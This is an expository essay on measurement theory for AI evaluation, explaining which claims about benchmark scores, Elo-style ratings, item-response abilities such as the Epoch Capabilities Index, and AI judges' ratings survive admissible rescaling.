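# Which claims about AI benchmark scores and reward values survive rescaling

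## Scales, rescaling and the test a claim must pass

A scale of measurement is a rule that assigns numbers to things so that relations among the numbers represent relations among the things. Most scales involve some arbitrary choices. Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures equally well, but they put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes, so a claim about temperature can be true on one scale and false on the other. The claim that 20°C is "twice as hot" as 10°C matches the Celsius numbers but fails in Fahrenheit, where the same temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of only 1.36. The claim that the rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C holds on both scales, because both rises are 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) uses both examples in studying which comparisons between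 search engines depend on the scoring formula.

Rescaling means applying an admissible transformation, which is a change of numbers that records the facts as well as the old numbers did. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is an example. The claim about equal rises survives this conversion but the claim about doubling does not, which is a good reason to think the doubling was a fact about the Celsius scale and not about the heat.

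Much of what people write about AI rests on numbers that can be rescaled in this way. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A system's score is usually the share of items it gets right, or an average of marks from a human or AI judge. Training uses such numbers too. A policy is the rule by which an agent or language model chooses what to do in each situation. A reward function gives a number to each step or answer, and training adjusts the policy to make those numbers large. When nobody can write down a rule for assigning the numbers, as with the quality of an essay, developers train a network, called a reward model, on human or AI preferences to supply them.

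Scores and rewards serve different purposes, but people could often have chosen a different scale for either. A judge who marks from 1 to 10 could have marked from 0 to 100. Adding 5 to every reward turns rewards of 2 and 1 into 7 and 6. The first answer still ranks higher, but it no longer has twice the reward of the second. Readers therefore need to check which claims would still hold on another, equally good scale.

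### How numbers come to stand for things

The usual answer starts from the representational theory of measurement, which *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) laid out for psychologists. The theory begins with objects and what people can observe about them before assigning numbers. With a set of rods, for example, people can lay two side by side to see which is longer, or end to end to make a longer one. The task is then to find numbers that match both observations, so that the longer rod gets the larger number and two rods laid end to end get the sum of their numbers. People can then work out how far two rods will reach by adding their numbers, without touching the rods.

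Justifying a scale requires two proofs. A representation theorem shows that suitable numbers exist, and a uniqueness theorem shows how much freedom remains in choosing them.

Numbers cannot represent every relation. If player A regularly beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no three numbers can represent "beats", because A's number would have to exceed itself. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, list the conditions under which numbers can represent the lengths of rods. Comparisons must be transitive (if a is at least as long as b, and b as c, then a is at least as long as c). The order of joining rods must not matter, joining the same rod to both sides must not change a comparison, and joining must always add length. People can check these conditions with actual rods, but they cannot directly check a further one, that enough copies of a short rod will eventually match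 any long one. For AI, *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) suggests "is at least as capable as" as the relation for numbers to represent, and warns that a system may excel at some tasks and lag on others, in which case there might be no single numerical scale for capability.

Uniqueness is where rescaling comes from. Suppose two people number the same rods, both correctly, and the shortest rod gets a number k times as large from one person as from the other. A rod as long as n short ones must get n times the short rod's number from both people, so its two numbers differ by the factor k as well. All the freedom sits in that one factor, the choice of unit. (Luce and Suppes give the argument for equal weights on a balance. Rods that are no whole multiple of the shortest need a finer version of it.)

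A ranking alone allows far more choices of numbers. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, shows how to number a person's preferences one item at a time. The first item gets any positive number, say 4. If the person prefers the second item to the first, it gets half a point more, 4.5; if not, it gets half the number, 2. A third item that falls between the two gets their average, and later items are numbered the same way. The spacing between seemingly precise values such as 4.25 and 4.5 comes from the procedure, not the person's preferences, so any other numbers in the same order record the ranking just as well.

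### Five types of scale

The familiar names for these degrees of freedom come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members still disagreed about as much as when they began. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave the scale intact.

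On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any one-to-one exchange of labels is admissible. An ordinal scale records only order, so its admissible transformations are all those that keep the numbers in the same order. The hardness of minerals, ranked by which mineral scratches which, is a standard example. An interval scale also fixes how gaps compare in size, so it admits only positive affine transformations, which replace every number x with ax + b, where a and b are constants and a is positive. Celsius converts to Fahrenheit with a = 9/5 and b = 32, and dates convert from one calendar to another in the same way. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, also has a non-arbitrary zero, so the only admissible transformation is multiplication by a positive constant.

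Each of these sets of transformations contains the next, so a claim that survives on an ordinal scale also survives on an interval or ratio scale.

Suppes and Zinnes add the absolute scale, which admits no change. Their example is a count of seven people in a room. Stevens had put counting among the ratio scales, but Suppes and Zinnes have the better argument, since no choice of unit can turn seven people into fourteen. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, says that probability is absolute too. The number of items a model solved is on an absolute scale when it is used only as a count, but which scale it is on as a measure of the model's ability is a separate question.

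Stevens tied each type of scale to something people can do, such as judging two intervals equal. Suppes and Zinnes dropped that requirement. They classify a scale by working out all the numberings that fit the observations and seeing how those numberings differ. If they differ only by positive affine transformations, the scale is an interval scale, however indirect the observations were.

### The test

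A numerical claim is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales in it. This is nearly word for word the definition Suppes and Zinnes give. "Meaningful" is a technical term here and amounts to "survives rescaling".

When a claim involves several scales, each can be transformed independently, as Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025) explain in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*. This makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose Ann weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.6 metres tall, and Ben weighs 79 kilograms and is 1.9 metres tall. Adding weight to height gives Ann the higher total, 81.6 to 80.9. With heights in centimetres, Ben has the higher total, 269 to 240. The claim that Ann's total is higher would survive if kilograms and metres always had to change by the same factor, but they don't.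 Some scales are linked, however. Changing the unit of mass also changes the numbers for density, and the test has to account for that. Two readings on one scale also change together, so Ann's and Ben's heights are both in metres or both in centimetres. Marks from two judges who each chose their own scale are more like weight and height, because each judge's scale can change independently.

A claim can pass the test and still be false. "A mouse weighs more than an elephant", an example from Ferrante and colleagues, is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight. A claim that fails the test may still be true on the scale being used. If yesterday's high was 100°F and today's is 110°F, today's number is 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit, but the ratio is 1.15 in Celsius.

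Suppes and Zinnes grant that "1.10 times as high in Fahrenheit" is true with the scale named, but they argue that it describes the weather only relative to an arbitrary choice of units. No experiment in meteorology could pick out Fahrenheit as the right scale. On a ratio scale, naming the unit removes this dependence. "This sample weighs 1.679 grams" is short for a ratio between the sample and a standard weight, and that ratio is the same in any unit.

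### Which claims survive on which scale

One counterexample is enough to show that a claim fails, but showing that it survives takes a little algebra. The most useful case is the comparison of averages. Replacing every x with ax + b, where a is positive, changes each group's mean from m to am + b, whatever the group's size. The group with the higher mean therefore keeps it, so comparing means is safe on an interval scale, but it is not safe on an ordinal one. Ferrante and colleagues imagine two wineries with five bottles each, numbered by an official sweetness class. The first winery's numbers are 6, 6, 12, 17 and 32, the second's are 3, 3, 3, 12 and 50, and the first has the higher mean, 14.6 against 14.2. If only the order of the classes counts, the squares of those numbers are just as good, but the means become 305.8 and 534.2, which puts the second winery well ahead. The medians keep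 their order, changing from 12 and 3 to 144 and 9.

For each common form of claim, the table lists the weakest of the five scale types on which it survives and a rescaling that breaks the claim on the next weaker type.

| Claim | Weakest scale on which it survives | What breaks it on the next weaker scale |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have the same value | Nominal | (nothing weaker) |
| A beats B | Ordinal | Exchange the labels 2 and 1 |
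| The median of one group is higher | Ordinal | Exchange the labels of the two medians |
| The gap from A to B exceeds the gap from C to D | Interval | Square the scores: 3 − 1 against 7 − 6 becomes 8 against 13 |
| The gap from A to B is twice the gap from C to D | Interval | Square the scores: 2 against 1 becomes 8 against 13 |
| The mean of one group is higher | Interval | Square the scores: 14.6 against 14.2 becomes 305.8 against 534.2 |
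| A is twice B | Ratio | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 20 and 10 become 68 and 50 |
| A and B together exceed C | Ratio | Subtract 1 from each: 1 + 2 > 2 becomes 0 + 1 > 1, which is false |
| The geometric mean of one group is higher | Ratio | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 5.40 against 5.27 becomes 46.74 against 48.17 |
| A is exactly 7 | Absolute | Metres to centimetres: 7 becomes 700 |

"A is 10% better than B" is a claim about a ratio, so it belongs in the row with "A is twice B", even though it sounds more modest. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n numbers, and its figures in the table are temperatures in Paris and Rome, again from Ferrante and colleagues. The row on medians applies only when the median is one of the actual values. With an even number of values, people usually average the middle two, which depends on the spacing between values that an ordinal scale lacks.

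The two rows about gaps have slightly different requirements. Suppes and Zinnes place a "hyperordinal" type between ordinal and interval scales, whose transformations keep the order of the gaps as well as the order of the numbers. For example, one such transformation changes 1, 2, 4, 8 into 1, 2, 5, 15. Every gap that was larger than another is still larger, so the claim that one gap exceeds another survives. The claim that one gap is twice another doesn't, because the gap between the second and third numbers was double the gap between the first and second, and is now triple.

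Whether an operation is safe depends on the whole claim it appears in, so the table can't be turned into a list of permitted operations for each scale. Suppes and Zinnes show this with addition. On an interval scale, the claim "A plus B exceeds C" does not survive rescaling, but a comparison of means does, even though computing a mean also involves adding scores. Some claims that use addition don't survive on a ratio scale either, such as "A plus B exceeds the square of C."

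### Where the definition strains

Suppes and Zinnes themselves allow that invariance may be only a necessary condition for a claim to make sense. The definition also has a technical gap when a judge can tell two answers apart only if they differ by more than some threshold. Such a judge may find A as good as B and B as good as C and still prefer A to C. Two sets of numbers can both represent these judgments correctly without being transformations of each other, since one may give A and B the same number while the other gives them slightly different ones. Roberts and colleagues note that the definition needs modifying in such cases. The natural change is to require that a claim have the same truth value on every acceptable scale, whether or not the scales are transformations of each other.

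They also report the psychologist Joel Michell's objection that calling a statement "meaningless" encourages people to ignore it, when sometimes they should not. The objection is fair, because a claim that fails the test may still carry information about the scores as they stand. "Statistical libertarians" and "measurement bureaucrats", as *Measured Inference* calls them, have long disagreed about whether the test should restrict which statistics people use.

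Applying the test requires knowing which transformations are admissible, and the numbers alone do not determine that. The same property can be measured on different scales, depending on the method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, scratching minerals against each other yields only an order of hardness, but other methods, such as Brinell's and Vickers's, measure hardness on a ratio scale. One temperature can be called twice another when both are measured from absolute zero, and on that scale 20°C is about 3.5% hotter than 10°C. The measurement theorist Thierry Marchant uses the sentence "One can of corn weighs twice as much as a second". It is meaningful if the weights come from a balance, but not if they are marks on a five-point line from "light" to "heavy", although the numbers may be 4 and 2 in both cases.

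## Finding which rescalings a score allows

To find which transformations a score allows, people need to ask what they want its numbers to measure, and then which facts decide the number each thing gets. Any transformation that keeps the numbers in agreement with those facts is admissible.

One number can be on two scales at once, so it is easy to go wrong at the start. Suppose a model solves 62 of the 100 problems in a mathematics benchmark. As a count, 62 is on an absolute scale, but as a measure of mathematical ability it also depends on which problems the designers picked. Imagine there are only two kinds of problem, and three models solve the shares of each kind shown in the first two columns below. The last two columns give their scores on two possible benchmarks.

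| Model | Easy problems | Hard problems | Benchmark with 90 easy, 10 hard | Benchmark with 10 easy, 90 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 45.5 | 9.5 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 82 | 18 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 90.5 | 54.5 |

On the mostly easy benchmark, B leads A by 36.5 points and C leads B by 8.5. On the mostly hard one, B leads A by 8.5 points and C leads B by 36.5. Neither mix of problems is the right one for mathematical ability, so the sizes of the gaps depend on the benchmark as much as on the models. The order stays the same only because C is best on both kinds of problem and A is worst on both. If B were better at algebra and C at geometry, their order would also depend on the mix. Accuracy is therefore at best an ordinal measure of ability.

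According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, a score on a benchmark for agents describes the ability of a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it search, use tools and recover from errors.

### Counts, losses, times and ratings

The table gives the scale of each main kind of AI score when people use it only for what it records directly. None of these scores is known to provide more than a ranking when people use it to measure something broader, such as intelligence.

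| Score | Facts that fix it | Admissible transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items solved | A count on a fixed set of items | None |
| Log loss | The probabilities a model gave to a fixed text | Multiplication by a positive constant |
| Time or cost | A clock or a bill | Multiplication by a positive constant |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | Which answers the judge put above which | All increasing ones |
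| Bradley–Terry strength | The odds of winning in each pairing | Multiplication by a positive constant |
| Elo rating | The same odds, on a logarithmic scale | Positive affine |
| Latent ability with a logistic curve | The pattern of successes, plus the assumed curve | Positive affine |
| Latent ability with a curve of unknown shape | The pattern of successes | All increasing ones |

Log loss measures how well a language model predicts a text. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, a quarter gives 2 bits and certainty gives 0. Log loss is on a ratio scale because the losses on two passages add up and changing the base only multiplies every loss by the same constant. Comparing models by loss per token can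 mislead, however, because different models cut text differently. If model A's loss is 2.0 bits per token and its tokens average four characters, its loss is 0.5 bits per character. If model B's loss is 1.8 bits per token and its tokens average three characters, its loss is 0.6 bits per character. B looks better per token but worse per character because the conversion divides each model's loss by a different number.

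Time and money are also measured on ratio scales, but a task that takes twice as long as another is not necessarily twice as difficult. The difference between duration and difficulty matters for the time horizons published by the evaluator METR, which describe a model by the length of the tasks it can complete.

If a judge rates one answer 8 and another 7, the ratings show that the judge preferred the first, but nothing in the procedure makes the step from 7 to 8 equal to the step from 3 to 4. If judges also compared differences in quality, saying which of two was larger, and their answers were consistent, the ratings could reflect how the gaps compare.

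Some conversions discard information, so they are not rescalings. Stanford AIMS Lab lists four versions of the scores for MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, including the raw competition scores and a version that records only whether the system beat the median. Converting the raw scores to this above-median version gives many different results the same number.

### Ratings from wins and losses

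Ratings of players in a game show how a number can have meaningful gaps without anyone measuring a length or a time. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

If A and B have strengths a and b, the chance that B wins is b / (a + b), so the odds on A are a to b. Doubling every strength doesn't change the odds, but adding 1 to every strength does. If the model is right, strengths are therefore on a ratio scale, and "A is twice as strong as B" means A wins two games for every one that B wins.

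Elo ratings, which come from chess, record the same odds on a logarithmic scale. A player of strength a has the rating R = 400 × log₁₀(a), plus any constant, so a is proportional to 10^(R/400). For players rated R and S, the odds on the first are 10^(R/400) to 10^(S/400), which simplifies to

odds = 10^((R − S)/400).

The Elo formula uses only the gap between two ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 100 means odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning, whether the ratings are 1000 and 1100 or 2700 and 2800. Adding 1000 to every rating keeps the odds the same but changes the ratios between ratings, so "A's rating is 10% higher" does not survive rescaling. The 400 in the formula is also a convention. Replacing it with 200 would halve every gap, and the ratings would fit the same games equally well.

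The model behind these ratings can be tested against game results, which counts in its favour. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, the model implies that A beats C at 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. If A wins only 60% of those games, no set of strengths fits. Small errors in the model are much harder to detect. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model, which uses a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one. If A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 84% of the time, Thurstone's curve predicts that A beats C in 97.7% of games and the logistic curve predicts 96.5%. It would take about a thousand games between A and C to tell the two curves apart.

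Chatbot Arena applies the same mathematics to language models. People see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, describe this as the comparison method Thurstone proposed a century ago. A lead of 100 points there is a fact about winning votes from the people who use the site, on the questions they ask. It gives no unit for ability in mathematics. (Developers fit the same formula to preferences when they train reward models.)

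### Ability inferred from answers

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, treats each item as an opponent. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch gave the simplest version, in which a model has an ability θ, an item has a difficulty d, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. For ability θ and difficulty d, the odds of success are e^(θ − d). When two models attempt the same item, the difficulty cancels in the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the gap between their abilities and is the same for every item.

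In the Rasch model, if the difficulties are known, the number of items solved also contains all the information about ability that is in the answers. Suppose a model solves exactly one of two items, with difficulties d₁ and d₂. The chance that it solved only the first, divided by the chance that it solved only the second, is e^(d₂ − d₁). This ratio does not depend on ability, so knowing which item the model solved adds no information about its ability. Truong and Koyejo conclude that people should check that the Rasch model fits before they trust total scores. Even when it fits, equal gains in accuracy are not equal gains in ability. If all the items are equally difficult, going from 50% to 60% raises ability by 0.41 units, and going from 88% to 98% raises it by 1.90.

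Real items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model therefore gives each item a slope s as well:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))).

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time if the item's slope is 2, but only 62% if it is 0.5. When slopes differ between items, total scores lose information, because a success on a steep item is stronger evidence than a success on a shallow one. The same gap in ability also produces a larger odds ratio on steeper items.

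To fit the model, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match the observed answers. It cannot find a unique set. Take any solution, multiply every ability and difficulty by a positive number k, add a constant c to each, and divide every slope by k. The exponent becomes

(s/k) × ((kθ + c) − (kd + c)) = s(θ − d),

which is what it was before. Every predicted chance stays the same, so no answers could favour one set over the other. The abilities allow all positive affine transformations and appear to be on an interval scale.

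This argument assumes the logistic curve. That curve is the link function, which turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, and people choose it before they fit the model. In the Rasch model, we can replace each ability θ by u = e^θ and each difficulty d by v = e^d. The chance of success is then u / (u + v), and every prediction stays the same. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2, which were equally spaced, become 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so the second step is 2.7 times the first. Any other increasing transformation also preserves the predictions if we redraw the curves to match.

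Robert Mokken proposed a model that doesn't specify the shape of the curve relating ability to the chance of solving an item. It assumes that the answers depend on a single ability and that an AI model with more of it is never less likely to solve an item. Every increasing transformation of the ability scale is therefore admissible, and only the order of the abilities is meaningful.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

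The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory to put hundreds of models on one scale, although few of them have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index. They treat a whole benchmark as if it were a single item, and write a model's score on it, as a fraction of 1, as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

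C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (the capability at which a model scores 50%) and α is the benchmark's slope. The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

The fit doesn't determine the zero or the unit, so somebody has to choose them. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, a scale Epoch AI calls arbitrary. Converting the paper's figures to that scale would put GPT-4 at 125. GPT-5's number is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the first scale and 1.2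 times on the second, so rescaling changes that ratio. But on both scales, the gap from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the gap from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Refitting the model to new data is different from rescaling. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* lists GPT-4 at 126.19, with an uncertainty range of 120.78 to 130.06. The 126.19 estimate makes the first gap about five times the second, but the range allows almost any larger ratio. The estimates can also change when the same data is described differently. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even though no model's answers would change.

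Epoch AI describes the scale as linear and suggests that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In the statistical model, this means exactly that, on any one benchmark, a ten-point rise multiplies the ratio of the share solved to the share failed by the same factor, whatever the starting score. The fit can't show whether the two rises are equally impressive in any other sense, and Epoch AI warns that other things people care about need not be linear in the index.

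The exact meaning still depends on the logistic curve, so Ho and colleagues tried another link function. In their clipped linear version, the score is 0 up to a certain capability, then rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there. The two did almost equally well in cross-validation, which tests each curve on data left out of the fit. The logistic curve explained 86.41% of the variation in scores and the clipped line 86.83%. The logistic curve did better on two other criteria they report, the AIC and BIC. But the two curves imply different gaps in capability. If three models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark, the two steps in capability are equal under the logistic curve, while under the clipped line the first is about 1.5 times as large as the second.

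The disagreement should be milder over the whole index, because most models have taken some benchmark on which they score near the middle, where the logistic curve is almost straight. Broad patterns are therefore more reliable than comparisons between neighbouring gaps. Neither curve is exactly right. Both start from zero, but guessing on a four-option multiple-choice benchmark scores about 25%.

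The index also relies on one number being enough to describe each model's ability. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a refit with four abilities for each model, pinned to the same two anchors. Using several abilities allows more transformations of the scores, because the axes can usually be rotated without changing any prediction. Unless the fit includes a rule that prevents rotation, even the order of the models on a single axis can change.

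### Whether ability is a quantity at all

People who argue about which curve gives the right gaps between abilities assume that those gaps have sizes. The psychologist Joel Michell has challenged that assumption for decades. Things can have an order without having amounts that add up as lengths do, and Michell argues that whether a psychological attribute has such amounts is a question of fact. Psychologists mostly assume that it does. They fit a model that represents ability by a number and treat a good fit as proof that they have measured a quantity. A good fit doesn't prove this, because the exponential version of the Rasch model fits exactly as well as the usual version but spaces the abilities differently.

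With rods, people can settle the question by laying them end to end. Nobody can do that with two abilities, and the physicist Norman Campbell, a member of the British Association's committee, concluded that psychological attributes could not be measured. The economist Gérard Debreu in 1960, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey in 1964, found a way round the problem, called additive conjoint measurement. It needs two things that jointly affect a third, such as a model's ability and an item's easiness, which together affect the chance of success. It uses only the order of the results. Here is an invented case:

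| | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| Middling model | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Strong model | 60% | 70% | 90% |

These results pass the simplest check, which Luce and Tukey's theory calls single cancellation: the models come in the same order on every item, and the items come in the same order for every model. But no numbers for ability and easiness can be added to give the order of all the scores. The weak model does better on the medium item (30%) than the middling model does on the hard one (20%), so the step in easiness from hard to medium would have to be larger than the step in ability from weak to middling. The middling model does better on the easy item (80%) than the strong model does on the medium one (70%), so the step from medium to easy would have to be larger than the step from middling to strong. Together, the two steps in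 easiness would then be larger than the two steps in ability, and the weak model would do better on the easy item than the strong model does on the hard one. In fact, the weak model scores 45% and the strong model scores 60%.

This second check is called double cancellation. If the results pass it and meet some further conditions, ability and easiness can be given numbers whose sums reproduce the observed order, and these numbers are unique up to positive affine transformations. This doesn't require assuming a logistic curve, but people still have to agree to combine ability and easiness by adding, since multiplying would represent the same order with differently spaced numbers. Some of the further conditions concern infinite series of ever finer levels, which no finite set of results can test directly.

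This proof does not apply to the Epoch Capabilities Index, because the index gives benchmarks different slopes, and two curves with different slopes cross. One benchmark is then harder than another for models below the crossing and easier for models above it, which breaks single cancellation if there are models on both sides. Differences between models may break it as well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Models of similar capability therefore probably rank in a different order on different benchmarks.

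Followers of Rasch reply that designers should choose better items. In the Rasch model all slopes are equal and the curves never cross, so the predicted chances satisfy the conditions for conjoint measurement. If designers keep only items that fit, gaps in ability have a definite meaning in odds of success. Michell has objected that those gaps come from noise. If language models never slipped or guessed, each would solve every item below its ability and none above it, and the results would show only an order, so removing error would leave a weaker scale. This objection matters in practice, because a language model set always to choose the most probable next token will usually give the same answer to an item every time. Its chance of success then has to be an average over items that someone judges to be alike. Selecting items also means that the scale measures success only on those that remain,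 which may be a poor guide to mathematical ability in general.

Another reply is that the index is useful whether or not ability is a quantity. It predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well, and physicists used thermometers long before thermodynamics explained what equal steps of temperature were. This is a good reason to keep using the index, but it doesn't answer Michell's point, because any increasing transformation of the index would give the same predictions once the curves were redrawn to match. There may also be no single ability for the index to measure. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, in which separate skills support one another and a total score only summarises them, and note that the data often cannot distinguish these from models with an underlying ability.

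### Scales designed for AI

Perrier argues that researchers should establish the scale type of each thing they measure in AI, partly because engineers' risk-analysis tools require variables of known types. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt so far to build such scales. Its 18 rubrics rate how much an item demands abilities or knowledge, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time.

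Accuracy is a weak measure of ability because it depends on the mix of items, and the method removes this dependence. Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the items that mainly tested knowledge of natural science, and its ability was estimated at 4.3. Repeating the hardest items 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but its estimated ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change the estimate either, whereas it can in the Epoch index.

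Zhou and colleagues go further and say they designed ratio scales, on which level 6 demands twice as much as level 3, but the case for this is weaker. Their rule of thumb is that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve an item of level l, which means one in 100 at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. If the rule held, each step up would make solvers ten times rarer, so equal steps would have a clear meaning. But the rule would not determine where zero lies. It implies that everyone can solve items of level 1, while a second version in the same paper implies that nearly everyone can solve items of level 0. Moving the zero by one level turns 6 and 3 into 5 and 2, so the higher level is no longer twice the lower one.

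The equal steps also need evidence. Zhou and colleagues based the rule on rough rates of educational attainment, then extended it to all the scales, including those for reasoning and social understanding. They acknowledge that the examples in the rubrics show only an order. Their main check on the ratings compared GPT-4o's levels with levels that five people had agreed on, using a correlation that depends only on ranks. Counting how many people can solve items at each level would test the spacing.

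## Comparing two systems on one benchmark

In the simplest comparison, two systems attempt the same items, and every answer is either right or wrong. The claim "A has the higher accuracy" then survives every increasing transformation of the marks. If a right answer earns r points and a wrong one earns w, with r larger than w, a system with accuracy p averages w + (r − w)p points. This is a positive affine transformation of p, so the more accurate system always has the higher average. For example, if a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, accuracies of 60% and 50% become averages of 1.4 and 1.0.

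If each item can receive only two marks, changing their values without changing their order can't change which system leads, because there is only one gap between the marks. With three marks, the leader can depend on the relative sizes of the two gaps. Suppose a right answer always scores more than a blank, and a blank more than a wrong answer. System A answers 60 items correctly and 40 wrongly, while B answers 50 correctly and leaves 50 blank. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 0.1, A leads by 56 points to 50. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, B leads by 50 to 20.

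Even when each item is marked only right or wrong, the claim that one system outscores another can fail if items can be rescaled separately. Suppose A solves items 1 to 6 of a ten-item mathematics benchmark and B solves items 6 to 10. A leads by 6 to 5, but if item 10 counts three times, B leads by 7 to 6. A's lead survives every such reweighting only if A solves every item that B solves and at least one more. Reweighting doesn't affect the claim that A solved more of these ten items, but it matters for the claim that A is better at mathematics.

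### Graded answers and stochastic dominance

Suppose a judge rates three answers from each of two systems, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 10. A gets 5, 5 and 5, and B gets 2, 6 and 6. A has the higher mean, 5.00 against 4.67. If the ratings show only which answers the judge thought better, squaring them loses nothing, because it keeps them in the same order. But B has the higher mean after squaring, 25.3 against 25.0.

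B scores 2 on its bad answer and 6 on each of its two good ones, while A scores 5 on all three. A therefore leads only if the gap between 2 and 5 is more than twice the gap between 5 and 6. The gaps are 3 and 1 on the original scale, so A leads, but squaring the scores changes them to 21 and 11, which puts B ahead.

If two systems' ratings are distributed differently, the difference between their means keeps its sign under every increasing transformation exactly when one system *stochastically dominates* the other. System A stochastically dominates system B if, for every rating on the scale, the share of A's answers that get at least that rating is no smaller than B's share, and for some rating it is larger.

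The proof builds each rating up from the bottom of the scale. An answer rated 4 has the value of a 1, plus the gap from 1 to 2, the gap from 2 to 3 and the gap from 3 to 4. Each gap therefore adds to a system's mean in proportion to the share of answers that get past it, and

mean of A − mean of B = the sum, over all gaps, of (size of gap) × (A's share past it − B's share past it).

An increasing transformation can give the gaps any positive sizes. If A dominates B, A's share is at least as large as B's past every gap and larger past at least one, so A's mean is higher whatever the sizes. If A has the larger share past one gap and B has the larger share past another, a transformation can put either system ahead by making the gap where it has the larger share big enough. Neither system dominates in the example, because all of A's answers but only two-thirds of B's get at least a 5, while two-thirds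 of B's and none of A's get a 6.

When both systems have the same number of ratings, people can check for dominance by sorting each system's ratings and comparing the two lists position by position. Ratings of 3, 6 and 8 dominate ratings of 3, 5 and 7. Sorting ignores which item each rating came from, so a system can dominate another and still do worse on some items.

A does not dominate B if only B ever gets a 10, even if A beats B comfortably over a thousand answers. When dominance fails, people can still report shares of answers, such as "every answer from A got at least a 5, and two-thirds of B's answers got a 6". These shares stay the same under any increasing transformation, provided the cut-offs change along with the ratings.

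### Ratings from an AI judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge and average its ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models each rating as a band into which the judge's underlying score for an answer falls. The thresholds between bands need not be equally spaced, so the band for an 8 may be wider than the band for a 4.

Uneven bands matter when one system is more erratic than the other. Here is an invented case with 100 answers from each:

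| Rating | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 answers | 70 answers |
| 8 | 50 answers | 20 answers |
| 3 | none | 10 answers |
| Mean | 8.5 | 8.2 |

The steady system leads because the erratic one loses 0.5 points from its ten bad answers and gains only 0.2 from its twenty extra nines. The erratic system would lead if the gap from 8 to 9 were more than half the gap from 3 to 8. Someone choosing a system to suggest jokes might well think the gap is that large, but someone choosing one to give medical advice probably wouldn't.

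Narrow leads like this are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examines AI judges' ratings of pairs of answers in which one answer had been preferred. The ratings were high overall, the preferred answers scored only slightly higher, and ties were frequent. When the judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

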